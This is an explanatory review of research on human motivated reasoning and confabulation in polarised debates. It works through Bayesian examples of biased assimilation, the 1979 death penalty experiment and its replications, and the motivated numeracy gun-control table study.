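# Motivated reasoning and confabulation in polarised settings: when reflection hardens beliefs and when it does not

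## What it means to reason towards a conclusion one already holds

Motivated reasoning happens when a wish to reach a particular conclusion steers a person's thinking, usually without the person noticing. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) opens its review of the field with Francis Bacon's complaint, from 1620, that once the understanding has settled on something, it draws everything else in to support it. Psychologists have since reported the pattern in reasoning about capital punishment, gun control, climate change, the COVID-19 pandemic and video gaming. It causes the most trouble on questions that have split people into camps, because each camp has a conclusion to protect.

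If people want a belief they already hold to be true, thinking more may give them better defences of it without changing their minds. The usual advice to slow down and think may therefore not help people who disagree badly. Someone who spends an extra ten minutes on a study that embarrasses their party may spend them finding its flaws. The flaws may well be real, but the same person would never have looked for them had the study come out the other way.

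It is hard to establish whether people really do this, because the same response can have several explanations. Suppose a voter gives a low rating to an uncongenial study, meaning one that disagrees with the voter's own side or earlier view (a congenial study agrees). The voter may want to keep a conclusion and be defending it. Or the voter may have no such wish, but trust the study less because they already believe a good deal that points the other way. Or the voter may privately find the study decent and mark it down anyway to show support for the party, which researchers call expressive responding.

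### Wanting the truth and wanting an answer

Most later work starts from the distinction at the centre of Kunda's (1990) review of experiments, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*. A person with an accuracy goal wants to arrive at the true conclusion, whatever it is, while a person with a directional goal wants to arrive at a preferred one. People can hold both goals at once. In one experiment Kunda discusses, participants watched a taped discussion among three people, one of whom they expected to date. They paid more attention to that person, remembered more about them, and liked them better. Kunda attributes the closer attention to the accuracy goal and the extra liking to the directional goal.

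Experimenters create accuracy goals by making errors matter more without making any one answer more attractive, for instance by telling people that they will have to justify their judgment to others. This often works. When people judged guilt in a simulated murder trial, those who expected to justify themselves relied less on whatever they had heard first, but the warning had no effect if it came after they had taken in the evidence. Wanting to be right doesn't always help, because a person also needs a better method than the one they are using and has to recognise it as better. In another experiment, people who expected to justify their predictions thought in more complicated ways but made worse predictions, because they gave weight to irrelevant details.

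In Kunda's account of directional goals, a person who wants to reach a particular conclusion searches memory for beliefs and rules that could support it, and sometimes combines them into new beliefs that support it better. If the resulting case looks good enough to persuade a dispassionate observer, the person draws the conclusion. They do not realise that they searched only part of what they know, or that they would have found different material if they had wanted a different conclusion.

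Kunda writes that people reach the conclusion they want "only to the extent that reason permits". When they can't build a plausible case for it, they often accept the unwelcome answer. Kunda and colleagues showed this with students selected as extraverts or introverts. Both groups described themselves as more extraverted when the researchers suggested that extraversion was good for people than when they praised introversion. But whichever trait the researchers praised, the extraverts still rated themselves as far more extraverted than the introverts did, because students' memories of themselves limited how far their wishes could change their self-descriptions.

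A directional goal can even improve a person's statistical reasoning. In a puzzle about a hit-and-run accident, a witness says that the car was a green cab, and most people ignore how rare green cabs are. People who answered as the green company's lawyer took the proportion of green cabs into account when it was low. Kunda interprets this result cautiously, because playing a lawyer may simply make people think harder about every rule available. The result still shows why a good argument is weak evidence that the person making it has an open mind.

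### Reasons that were not the cause

People also defend choices they had no particular wish to make. Confabulation means sincerely giving reasons that were not the real cause of one's choice or belief. In one of the best-known demonstrations, described in Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), 52 passers-by in a mock consumer survey compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but when the interviewer asked why, nobody mentioned position. When asked directly whether position might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

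In a companion study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which hinted at answers to a later task. Students who had learned "ocean–moon", for example, were more likely to name Tide when the researchers asked for a detergent. Across eight such hints, the average share who gave the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the word pairs, yet they almost never offered them as an explanation. They said instead that Tide is the best-known detergent, or that their mother uses it.

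Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who answer a "why" question mostly work out what would plausibly lead someone to choose as they did, and report that, rather than looking inward at the process that produced the choice. The report is correct when the real cause is also a plausible one. Critics objected that the paper never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot see, and they faulted the statistics in some of the supporting studies. The broad claim that people have little or no access to their own reasoning is therefore open to dispute, but interpreting the stockings result requires only the narrower claim that sincere explanations are sometimes wrong.

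Nisbett and Wilson deliberately chose tasks in which people would have as little as possible to protect, such as comparing pairs of stockings. The confabulation they found can therefore be distinguished from motivated reasoning. On political questions, the two could easily occur together. A person who took a view on taxation from their parents may sincerely explain it with figures they learned years later, and may also have picked those figures because they suited the view. If so, refuting the figures might not change the view much.

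### Four requests that pass for reflection

"Think about it" can stand for at least four different requests, and there is little reason to expect them to have the same effect.

One way to reflect more is to take more time. Experimenters usually study this by limiting the time some people have. In *Reasoning about climate change*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook gave some participants a 28-second deadline and something to hold in memory while they judged an argument, and let others think without constraints. People given the extra time are not told how to use it.

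Asking people for their reasons is a more pointed request, and it sets off the kind of search that Kunda describes. The stockings study suggests that the reasons people find this way may not be the real ones. If people reason mainly to persuade one another, as the argumentative theory of reasoning holds, they should also be better at giving reasons than at meeting other requests.

Asking someone to explain how a thing works is different from asking for their reasons for supporting it. A supporter of a carbon tax can give many reasons for it (it is fair, it is overdue, economists like it) without saying how the tax would change what a power station burns. An explanation has to go step by step, so a person who doesn't know a step is more likely to notice.

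Finally, one can ask people to consider the opposite, which means supposing that the other answer is true, or that the evidence had come out the other way, and working out what they would then say. This is meant to change how they search, by sending them to material that a directional goal would lead them to skip. It differs from telling people to be fair, an instruction that someone who already feels objective has no obvious way to follow. Kunda lists several studies in which incentives or instructions to be accurate failed to remove a bias.

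### What deliberation should do, on three accounts

Psychologists disagree about what deliberation, or slow, effortful thinking, does to people's judgments. On the motivated reflection account, people use deliberation and reasoning skill to defend their side, so more deliberation should push partisans further apart. The legal scholar Dan Kahan, its best-known proponent, argued in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that goals can unconsciously steer systematic analysis as well as gut reactions. The belief-coherence account holds that deliberation brings judgments into line with what a person already believes about the question, whatever their party. On the classical account, deliberation makes judgments more accurate, so it should move everyone towards the truth.

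To tell these apart, researchers have to measure two things that people tend to run together. Partisan identity is a person's attachment to a political party or side. A prior belief is what the person thought about the specific factual question before seeing the new evidence. The two are correlated, but not so closely that one can stand in for the other: Bago and colleagues cite a Pew survey in which 53% of conservative Republicans said that human activity contributes to global warming at least to some degree. Those are the people on whom the accounts disagree. Take an argument that humans are warming the climate, and ask how more deliberation should change a reader's agreement with it:

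| Reader | Motivated reflection | Belief-coherence | Classical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat who already accepts the claim | up | up | up |
| Democrat who doubts it | up | down | up |
| Republican who already accepts it | down | up | up |
| Republican who doubts it | down | down | up |

A study that records only the reader's party averages together the believers and doubters in each party. Since most doubters are in one party, the motivated reflection and belief-coherence accounts then predict much the same result.

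### Why unequal ratings do not prove a motive

Experiments in this field often ask people to rate evidence. Researchers call it biased assimilation when people rate congenial evidence as better than equally good uncongenial evidence. Biased assimilation need not be a sign of wishful thinking, as a small calculation shows.

Ann gives some claim a probability of 0.9 and Bob gives it 0.1. A study comes out in favour of the claim. Before seeing the result, both thought the study was equally likely to report the truth or to report at random, like a coin toss.

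If the claim is true, the study will support it with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If the claim is false, only a random study can support it, so the probability is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A supporting result is therefore three times as likely if the claim is true. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief on new evidence, both Ann and Bob should multiply their odds by three, which moves both towards the claim. Ann's odds rise from 9:1 to 27:1, a probability of 0.96, and Bob's rise from 1:9 to 1:3, a probability of 0.25.

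Ann and Bob also differ on whether the study was sound. For Ann, the total probability of a supportive result was 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70, and the part that comes from a sound study of a true claim is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. She therefore thinks the study is 0.45 / 0.70, or 64%, likely to be sound. The same calculation for Bob gives 0.05 / 0.30, or 17%. They differ even though they read the same study, began with the same view of its quality, and have no preference about whether the claim is true.

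Ann and Bob then read a second study of the same kind, with the opposite result. The two results cancel, so Ann is back at 0.9 and Bob at 0.1. But Ann now thinks the study that supports her view is 60% likely to be sound and the one that opposes it 7% likely, while Bob thinks the reverse. On a questionnaire, these ratings would look like flagrant bias, even more so than their ratings after the first study.

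Hutmacher and colleagues call this the observational equivalence problem. People usually already believe what they want to be true, so wishes and prior beliefs predict the same ratings. The problem also arises in research on climate change, a much-studied case. Druckman and McGrath (2019), in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, reviewed that research and judged that the evidence "is not so clear" and fits another explanation equally well. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, find a similar fault in the usual experiments. Treatments meant to stir political motives also change other things that affect reasoning, so a difference between groups need not come from the motive.

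Ann could still be wrong. Bago and colleagues give the example of a four-year-old whose parents and grandparents all say that Santa Claus is real. The child has good reason to disbelieve a classmate who says otherwise, even though the classmate is correct.

### Better evidence of a motive

One way to test for motivated reasoning is to compare people who have the same prior beliefs but different stakes in the conclusion. Early research had found that smokers were less persuaded than non-smokers by the US Surgeon General's report on smoking, but smokers may have thought smoking fairly safe before they read it. Kunda addressed this problem with an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the risk as serious. Men showed no such difference, although they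 had presumably heard the same things about caffeine. The weakness of this design is that it assumes men and women started with the same beliefs.

A newer approach measures wishes and beliefs separately. Celniker and Ditto (2024), in *Of preferences and priors*, ran four studies with 4,010 participants, some of whom judged the quality of a piece of politically relevant research before learning its result. These blind ratings were the benchmark for the ratings of people who knew the result. A gap between the two would not be enough to show a motive, because prior beliefs alone can produce one, as with Ann and Bob, who would both say 50% blind, then 64% and 17% once they knew the result. The researchers therefore modelled both people's preferences (such as whether they support a policy) and their prior beliefs (such as whether they think it works), and found that each shifted the ratings independently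 of the other. This is much harder to explain without a motive than unequal ratings alone, and it suggests that the effect probably comes partly from wishes and partly from prior beliefs.

Even this isn't conclusive. Hutmacher and colleagues note that people may believe a policy works because they want it, or want it because they believe it works, and two survey questions can't fully separate these. Experiments also can't settle whether a study's quality should be judged independently of its result. If it should, Ann is biased and the blind rating is the right one. If a surprising result is a legitimate reason for suspicion, Ann's reasoning is fine, provided she had good grounds for the 0.9. She may have arrived at it by choosing which sources to trust.

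### When opposed people should move apart

The ratings were weak evidence, but the direction in which Ann's and Bob's views moved may be stronger. Both moved the same way after the first study and returned to where they began after the second. Attitude polarisation, in which opposed people move further apart after seeing the same evidence, seems like something sound reasoning could never produce, and many psychologists have said so.

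Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, showed that people who reason correctly from the same evidence can still move apart. Ann and Bob moved together because they differed only about the claim. But suppose two spectators glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. Both reason correctly, but the one who thinks Smith is playing white concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while the one who thinks Smith is playing black concludes that Jones is.

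The same thing can happen with research findings. In one of their models, Alice thinks a claim is probably true (0.8) but that the experts probably reject it, and Bob thinks the reverse. Both assume that when the experts are right, 90% of studies reach the right answer, and that when the experts are wrong, only half do, because researchers' expectations influence their results. Both then see two studies, one supporting the claim and one opposing it. Mixed results are more likely when the experts are wrong, and if the experts are wrong, Alice thinks the claim is most likely true and Bob thinks it is most likely false. Alice's confidence in the claim therefore rises from 0.8 to about 0.88, and Bob's falls from 0.2 to about 0.12. Jern and colleagues do not say that participants in any real experiment reasoned like this, only that the published results could not rule it out.

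They also tested whether people behave this way when nothing is at stake. Their 417 participants diagnosed a patient with one of four fictitious diseases, using a chart of how common each disease was and two contradictory test results. In one version, Bayes' rule implied that participants should become more certain of the first diagnosis. When participants in that version had to pick which test was accurate, 43% became more certain, compared with 22% in a control group. When they did not have to pick, the most common response was to become less certain. The researchers call this "qualified support", which seems fair.

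Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues, in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, repeated the task with 314 adults and got a similar pattern, 44.8% against 30.5%. However, the group that should have polarised did not differ from the control group in how far beliefs moved. People seemed to keep only a couple of possibilities in mind at once, which made them polarise less than ideal reasoners would. The researchers suggest this may help explain why corrections of false claims rarely backfire. In a second study with 1,206 people, one possible answer would have raised participants' own taxes, but the researchers found little sign that this changed how people used the new evidence. A hypothetical tax rise is a mild threat compared with a threat to political identity, so this result is better evidence about the task than about partisans.

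The Bayesian defence has a limit too, because a standard Bayesian can never expect to become surer in a known direction. Before Ann opens the first study, there is a 70% chance that it will support the claim and raise her confidence to 0.96, and a 30% chance that it will oppose the claim and lower her confidence to 0.75. Weighted by those chances, the average is 0.9, where Ann started. This balance holds whatever background beliefs one adds, including the kind that Jern and colleagues use. Dorst raises this objection to most rational accounts of polarisation in *Rational Polarization*, and explains it for a general audience in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*. Real people often can predict which way their views will drift, for instance when they choose whom to spend time with. By the standard rule, a person who knows in advance that an hour's reflection will leave them more convinced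 of their present view has already gone wrong somewhere. Dorst thinks that such predictable drift can still be rational, but has to give up some of the standard assumptions to say so.

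## Reading mixed evidence on the death penalty

Much of this research goes back to a 1970s experiment at Stanford University. In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment the same two studies, one suggesting that executions deter murder and one suggesting that they do not. Both groups reported becoming more attached to their original views, although one might expect contradictory results to leave them unmoved or a little less sure.

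### The experiment, card by card

The researchers first surveyed 151 undergraduates in class, asking whether they favoured the death penalty, whether they thought it deterred murder, and whether they thought the research supported them. They then invited 48 whose answers were strong and consistent, half of them supporters and half opponents. This produced two clearly opposed groups, but it excluded the people whose responses could best have helped distinguish the effects of wishes from those of prior beliefs, such as a student who favoured executions but doubted that they deterred anyone.

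Lord and colleagues made up both studies. One compared murder rates before and after states adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. Which study supported deterrence and which contradicted it varied from student to student, so a preference for one kind of research could not explain the ratings.

Each student began with a card that gave only the result of one study, and rated on a scale from −8 to 8 how much it had changed their support for the death penalty and their belief in deterrence. A second card described the method, along with critics' objections and the researchers' reply. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the experiment in 2014 with nearly the same wording. Their appendix reprints one of the invented studies, which found that the state with the death penalty had the higher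 murder rate in eight of ten pairs of neighbouring states. Critics objected that other pairs might have given the opposite result, so the researchers tried a different set and got the same result in seven pairs out of ten.

After the second card, the student rated the quality of the research and how convincing it was, wrote an essay explaining the ratings, and estimated again how much their own views had changed. They then repeated these steps with the study with the opposite result. The table gives average ratings from both experiments. Positive changes are shifts towards support for the death penalty or belief that it deters crime.

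| | 1979 supporters | 1979 opponents | 2014 supporters | 2014 opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the study for deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −0.6 |
| Quality of the study against deterrence | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Reported change in support for the death penalty | 1.5 | −1.7 | 2.6 | −3.1 |
| Reported change in belief in deterrence | 1.4 | −1.8 | 2.8 | −3.5 |

As Lord and colleagues had predicted, both sides gave higher ratings to the study that agreed with them. Opponents in the 1979 experiment rated even that study slightly below neutral.

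After reading the first card, which gave only the results, both groups said they had moved with the evidence. In response to the study against deterrence, for example, supporters reported becoming 0.7 points less favourable to the death penalty, and opponents 0.9 points less. After the second card, which added details and criticisms, supporters instead reported a shift of 0.7 points towards the death penalty in response to that same study. Opponents likewise moved further against the death penalty in response to the study they disliked. So the hardening appeared once the students had material to criticise, although both studies came with objections and replies.

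### How far anyone had really moved

The students estimated all these changes themselves, and people find it hard to judge how far their views have moved. Like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, they may give whatever answer seems plausible. Someone who has just written an essay on a study's failings would find it odd to add that the study had persuaded them.

A researcher can avoid this problem by measuring attitudes before and after the reading and subtracting. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies to test how general the 1979 result was. They again found substantial biased assimilation, and on capital punishment they found polarisation when people reported their own change. But according to Guess and Coppock's appendix, no replication that used before-and-after measures has found polarisation, including the work of Miller and colleagues.

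Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that mixed evidence occasionally pushes a person from a moderate view to an extreme one. They distinguished this from moving from no view to a moderate one, which may only mean that the person has worked out what they think.

The 2014 replication shows the measurement problem clearly because Guess and Coppock used both methods on the same 118 people. They found the 1979 pattern when they asked the 1979 questions, with even larger reported shifts, but got a different result when they compared attitudes before and after.

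Guess and Coppock also identified a more basic flaw in the original design. Everyone read the same mixture of evidence, so there was no comparison group to show what effect it had. They therefore added studies with inconclusive results and randomly assigned people to one of six pairs, ranging from two studies supporting deterrence to two against it. By the corrected count in their later *Errata*, 686 people took part, including the 118.

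People who read two studies supporting deterrence ended about one point higher on a seven-point scale of belief in deterrence than people who read two studies against it, whether they supported or opposed the death penalty. Support for the death penalty itself moved less, by about 0.7 points among supporters and 0.2 among opponents, and the estimates behind the opponents' figure were not statistically significant. Many opponents presumably had other reasons for their view, such as the risk of executing an innocent person, so they could accept the evidence on deterrence and still oppose executions.

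Guess and Coppock ran two further experiments. In one, 2,122 Americans saw invented evidence on gun laws soon after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. Their views on specific policies barely moved, though supporters of stricter laws became about eight percentage points less likely to favour them after reading that such laws go with more gun crime. In the other, 1,169 people watched videos about the minimum wage, which shifted opinions considerably. Across the three experiments, 23 of the 24 main estimates ran in the direction of the evidence, and neither partisans nor people with extreme views showed a backlash. These are group averages, so a few individuals may have moved against the evidence.

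None of this undermines the ratings, which replicated very well. People gave lower ratings to the study that contradicted their views, but on deterrence they still moved towards its conclusion, as Bob did in the worked example.

### Extra scrutiny for unwelcome arguments

People may judge evidence against their views more harshly partly because they spend longer on it. In two experiments, Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people took more time over arguments that went against their prior beliefs, produced more refutations of them, and judged them weaker. Taber and Lodge (2006) reported a similar pattern in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*. Their students spent longer on arguments they disagreed with about gun control and affirmative action, and mostly wrote down objections to them. The bias was stronger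 among students who knew more about politics. Taber and Lodge also measured attitudes before and after, and found that they became more extreme, so not all polarisation can be put down to self-report.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly argued in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008) that people who scrutinise uncongenial evidence more closely can end up justified in a more extreme view, even though this looks like bad reasoning. A study supports a conclusion less strongly if something else could explain its result. People who search harder for other explanations tend to find more, and people can only weigh the explanations they know about. So if someone has spent an hour on the uncongenial study and five minutes on the congenial one, the considerations they now have may really favour the view they started with. The argument doesn't depend on whether they divided their time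 well.

For example, suppose the studies are like those Ann and Bob read, with half of them sound and the rest reporting at random, and that a sound study is never wrong. A reader who gives a claim a 25% chance of being true reads one study for it and one against. The results cancel, so the reader stays at 25%. The reader then checks only the supporting study, thoroughly enough to find any flaw. That study can be sound only if the claim is true, and the chance that it is sound is 1 in 6.

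The reader therefore has a 5 in 6 chance of finding a flaw, which should lower their confidence in the claim from 25% to 10%. Kelly is right about a reader who finds one. They looked only where it suited them, but their hardened view is still correct given what they found. There is also a 1 in 6 chance that the reader finds no flaw, in which case the study must be sound and they should accept the claim outright. Weighted by their chances, the two outcomes average 25%, so the reader can't expect the search to help their side.

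Lopsided scrutiny is harmless, then, if readers give an unwelcome study full credit for surviving it. A real search misses some flaws, so surviving one should count for less than in the example, but it should still count. Many readers probably don't give this credit. When they find no serious flaw, it is tempting to keep looking or to treat a quibble as a fatal objection. If everyone gave proper credit, some careful readers would switch sides, and a whole camp would not drift predictably towards its own view.

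Stanley, Henne and colleagues (2019), in *Resistance to Position Change, Motivated Reasoning, and Polarization*, raised a different worry, that the students in Taber and Lodge's experiment had probably heard many of the arguments before. Someone who had thought gun control through years ago and found one side stronger would rate that side's arguments higher again without any new bias. They therefore asked 3,001 Americans about five less heated issues: fracking, animal testing, drone strikes, the gold standard and standardised school tests. Participants chose a side and rated their confidence from 1 to 9. They then rated eight reasons for their side, eight against it, or all sixteen, and chose again.

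Of the 1,000 people who read both sets of reasons, 85 switched sides, and the rate was about twice as high among people who read only opposing reasons. Among people who kept their position and read only one set, ratings were about 1.8 points higher for supporting reasons than for opposing ones. The gap was the same after the researchers allowed for what participants already knew and which reasons were new to them. It was still 1.5 points among people who said they had chosen their side on a gut feeling, with no reasons. This is better evidence of bias than the death penalty ratings, because these people had fewer reasons of their own to rely on. But a gut feeling about fracking can still rest on a prior belief about, say, energy companies.

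The evidence of polarisation is weaker. Stanley and colleagues report that people who read both sides became more confident, by 0.36 points, but they calculated this only for the 915 who kept their position. In the arithmetic above, leaving out the readers who switch would leave only those who hardened, even though nobody reasoned badly, and the same could be true here. The gain adds up to about 330 points, which the 85 switchers would cancel if each moved about four points, for instance from a confidence of 3 on one side to 3 on the other. People who read only opposing reasons and kept their position became slightly less confident, by 0.11 points.

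### Being fair and considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, compared two instructions that might reduce the bias. They asked some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to consider, as they judged each study, whether they would have given it the same rating if it had produced the opposite result. Considering the opposite reduced biased assimilation more than trying to be fair did. The same was true in a second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality, and when the materials themselves drew attention to the opposite possibility.

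Participants may have been trying to please the researchers, but the instruction to be fair makes the researchers' wishes at least as obvious, and it worked less well. A more serious limit is that the experiment can't show where the bias came from. Ann, who has no wish either way, would also change her ratings if she followed the more effective instruction, because she would be judging the method without using the result. The experiment does suggest that people can judge a study's method separately from its result when someone tells them how.

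Imagining an opposite result is also different from imagining an opponent. Generating arguments against their own views usually makes people more open to the other side. But in three experiments with 2,734 people, summarised in Lewis's *Questionable decisions* (2019), Catapano, Tormala and Rucker found that taking the perspective of someone who held the opposing view while generating these arguments made people less receptive to it.

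### How large the bias is, and whether both sides share it

The 1979 experiment had only 48 participants, so its effect may have been unusually large. Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, combined 51 American experiments with 18,815 participants. They included only experiments that gave people closely matched information, such as the same study with opposite results or the same policy endorsed by different parties. The average correlation between how well the information fitted participants' politics and how favourably they rated it was 0.245, so this fit accounted for about 6% of the variation in ratings. The correlation in the 1979 experiment was 0.643.

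Even 0.245 may be a little high, because the average was 0.266 in published studies and 0.139 in unpublished ones. Two other checks, however, found no sign of publication bias. Ditto and colleagues also estimate that the true effect in a given study could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 0.5.

They mainly wanted to know whether one side was more biased. Liberals averaged 0.235 and conservatives 0.255, and the difference within studies was close to zero. Jonathan Baron and John Jost objected in 2019, in *False Equivalence*, that this doesn't show the two sides to be equally biased. Most of the experimenters had not set out to compare liberals with conservatives, and had chosen their issues and materials for other purposes. Baron and Jost think those choices made a difference between the sides less likely to appear. The average therefore doesn't show whether liberals and conservatives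 are equally biased on the questions that divide them.

Baron and Jost also argued that the ratings need not be irrational, and that calling them biased makes little sense without some standard of accuracy. Ditto and colleagues had acknowledged that explanations based on prior beliefs are "notoriously difficult to rule out completely". They thought that matching the information closely and asking people about its quality instead of its conclusion made such explanations less plausible. But Ann and Bob read exactly the same study, answered a question about its quality, and still gave ratings of 64% and 17%.

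In 27 of the 51 experiments, researchers varied who was behind a policy or action instead of what it contained. One of these, by Geoffrey Cohen, had the largest effect in the collection, 0.696. Cohen showed Democrats and Republicans the same welfare policies and told them that one party or the other strongly supported each. Participants preferred whatever their own party supported. They may have been siding with their party, or they may have known little about welfare and taken the endorsement as a reasonable clue to what the policy would do.

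## Number skills and the gun-control table

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, asked Americans to read a small table of results and changed only what the table was about. The table had one correct interpretation, unlike ratings of a death penalty study, which can't be checked against a right answer. They reported that people who were good with numbers used their skill mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. Supporters of the motivated reflection account often cite this as their strongest evidence. Other researchers have since repeated the experiment many times, and most found that politics affects how people read the table, but few found that the effect is larger among people with better number skills.

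### A table with a right answer

In the spring of 2013, 1,111 American adults each solved one problem online. Some of them read about a new cream for skin rashes. The researchers explained that rashes sometimes get better or worse on their own, so doctors had compared patients who used the cream with patients who did not:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
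| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or more likely to get worse than people who didn't.

Patients did better without the cream. Of the 298 who used it, 223 (74.8%) got better, compared with 107 (83.6%) of the 128 who did not.

Most people don't work out these rates. Earlier research had shown that they tend to use one of two shortcuts, and Kahan and colleagues chose numbers that would make both give the wrong answer, so people who rely on either one do worse than if they had guessed at random. Some people look only at the patients who used the cream, see that 223 got better and 75 got worse, and conclude that it works, ignoring that most untreated patients got better too. Others look only at the patients who got better, see 223 with the cream and 107 without it, and reach the same conclusion, ignoring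 that more than twice as many patients used the cream as did not.

Other participants saw the same four numbers with the column headings switched. In that version, 74.8% of treated patients got worse, compared with 83.6% of untreated patients, so the cream helped. Both shortcuts wrongly suggested that it did harm. The researchers used both versions to tell whether people were reading the numbers or just assuming that creams work.

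The remaining participants read about a city government that was considering a ban on carrying concealed handguns in public. Their table showed how many cities with and without such a ban saw crime fall or rise in the following year. The numbers were the same as for the cream, and the headings again came in both orders. A liberal Democrat would presumably hope that the ban reduced crime, and a conservative Republican that it increased it.

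Participants also took a nine-question test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. A standard numeracy question asks what percentage of lottery tickets win a car if the chance of winning is 1 in 1,000. Three of the nine questions came from the cognitive reflection test, which tempts people into quick wrong answers. A newer question in the same style asks what place you are in if you pass the runner in second. Many people want to say first, but the correct answer is second. The average participant answered 3.7 of the nine questions correctly.

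### When skill helped

Overall, 59% of participants gave the wrong answer. Even in the top half of the numeracy scale, only 48% of people got the skin-cream table right, compared with 75% in roughly the top tenth. Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on the skin-cream table.

Only 57% of the top tenth in numeracy read the gun tables correctly, and how much skill helped depended on the reader's politics and on which result the table showed. The next table compares people who got seven numeracy questions right with people who got three right. It shows the researchers' model estimates of how many percentage points more likely the high scorers were to read the gun table correctly.

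| Reader | Crime fell under the ban | Crime rose under the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrat | +32 | +11 |
| Conservative Republican | +3 | +21 |

Number skills made a clear difference only when the right answer suited a person's politics. As a result, high scorers were more divided than low scorers. Among low scorers, partisans whose side the data supported were 25 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than those whose side it contradicted. Among high scorers, the gap was 45 points. The 20-point increase has a margin of error of 16 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 36, which is rather imprecise for a result that so much other work relies on.

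Kahan and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that a person of average politics and numeracy was 26 percentage points more likely to read the gun table correctly when it showed that crime had risen. They suggest that many people of all political views expected a gun ban to be ineffective. If so, this expectation changed people's answers about as much as party did among people with low numeracy scores.

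### Protecting an identity, or checking a surprise

Kahan and colleagues attribute their results to what they call identity-protective cognition. One person's opinion about gun laws has practically no effect on crime, but someone who holds an opinion their group rejects can lose the trust of friends and colleagues. It may therefore make sense for individuals to believe what their group believes, even if everyone is worse off when all groups do so. Better reasoners should be better at keeping their beliefs in line with their group's. The researchers stress that few factual questions become badges of group membership. Americans, for example, are not divided over whether antibiotics work against bacterial infections.

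Suppose the table, read correctly, shows that crime rose under the ban. A liberal who takes a shortcut concludes that crime fell, likes that answer and stops. A conservative who takes the same shortcut dislikes the answer and looks again. A conservative who is good with numbers will then find the mistake, but one who isn't may not. This explains why number skills helped mostly when the correct answer was congenial. Kahan and colleagues also point out that participants can't simply have ticked whatever their side would say, because then those with weak number skills would have done as well as those with strong ones whenever the correct answer was congenial.

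Philosophers have questioned whether this is motivated reasoning. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) argues that the mechanism involves motivation to reason but not motivated reasoning as Kahan uses the term. The conservative in the example does the arithmetic correctly, and the liberal gives up too soon. Still, people who keep thinking only when they dislike the answer so far are letting their wishes influence their reasoning, which fits the broader definition that most psychologists use. The objection matters in practice because it is probably easier to get someone to check a calculation than to stop them from distorting one.

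A more damaging possibility is that the conservative looks again out of surprise. Someone who already believes that gun bans increase crime has a reason to double-check a result that seems to show the opposite, whatever their party thinks. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2021) similarly argued that people who score well on reasoning tests may rely more on their prior beliefs, not on their party. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022) quotes Kahan's answer that the wish to agree with one's group causes both the prior beliefs and the biased reading of new evidence. Kahan may be right, but he and his colleagues classified people only by their politics, so their gun-table results can't show which explanation is correct.

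Kahan's other evidence includes surveys in which the Americans who know most about science are also the most divided about climate change and nuclear power. In an experiment that Kahan published in 2013, people with higher scores on the cognitive reflection test were more likely to accept or reject evidence according to whether it suited their politics. The evidence in the experiment contained no numbers, but it was complicated enough that a careless reader might not have noticed which side it favoured. The surveys are open to the same doubt as the table, because people who know more science may also have more prior beliefs to draw on.

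### Who found the effect again

Kahan and Peters repeated the experiment with 1,596 people and got the same result. Nurse and Grant also found it among 504 Australians who read tables about climate change. Researchers disagree about which other studies replicated it. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, include an experiment by Washburn and Skitka, with 1,347 people and several political issues, and three experiments on gun laws by Khanna and Sood. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count the Australian study as the only successful replication by an independent team. The lists may differ because "the effect" can mean either the partisan gap or the growth of that gap with numerical skill.

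One of the first reported failures to replicate came from Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*. They found motivated reasoning in general, but no sign that numerate people did more of it. Kahan wrote to them that it was misleading to call this a failed replication, because their sample was too small and varied too little in numeracy and politics. *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018) reprints the exchange. Kahan had a point, because the experiment had 55 participants, nearly all liberal, and so could not show whether the gap between left and right is wider among numerate people.

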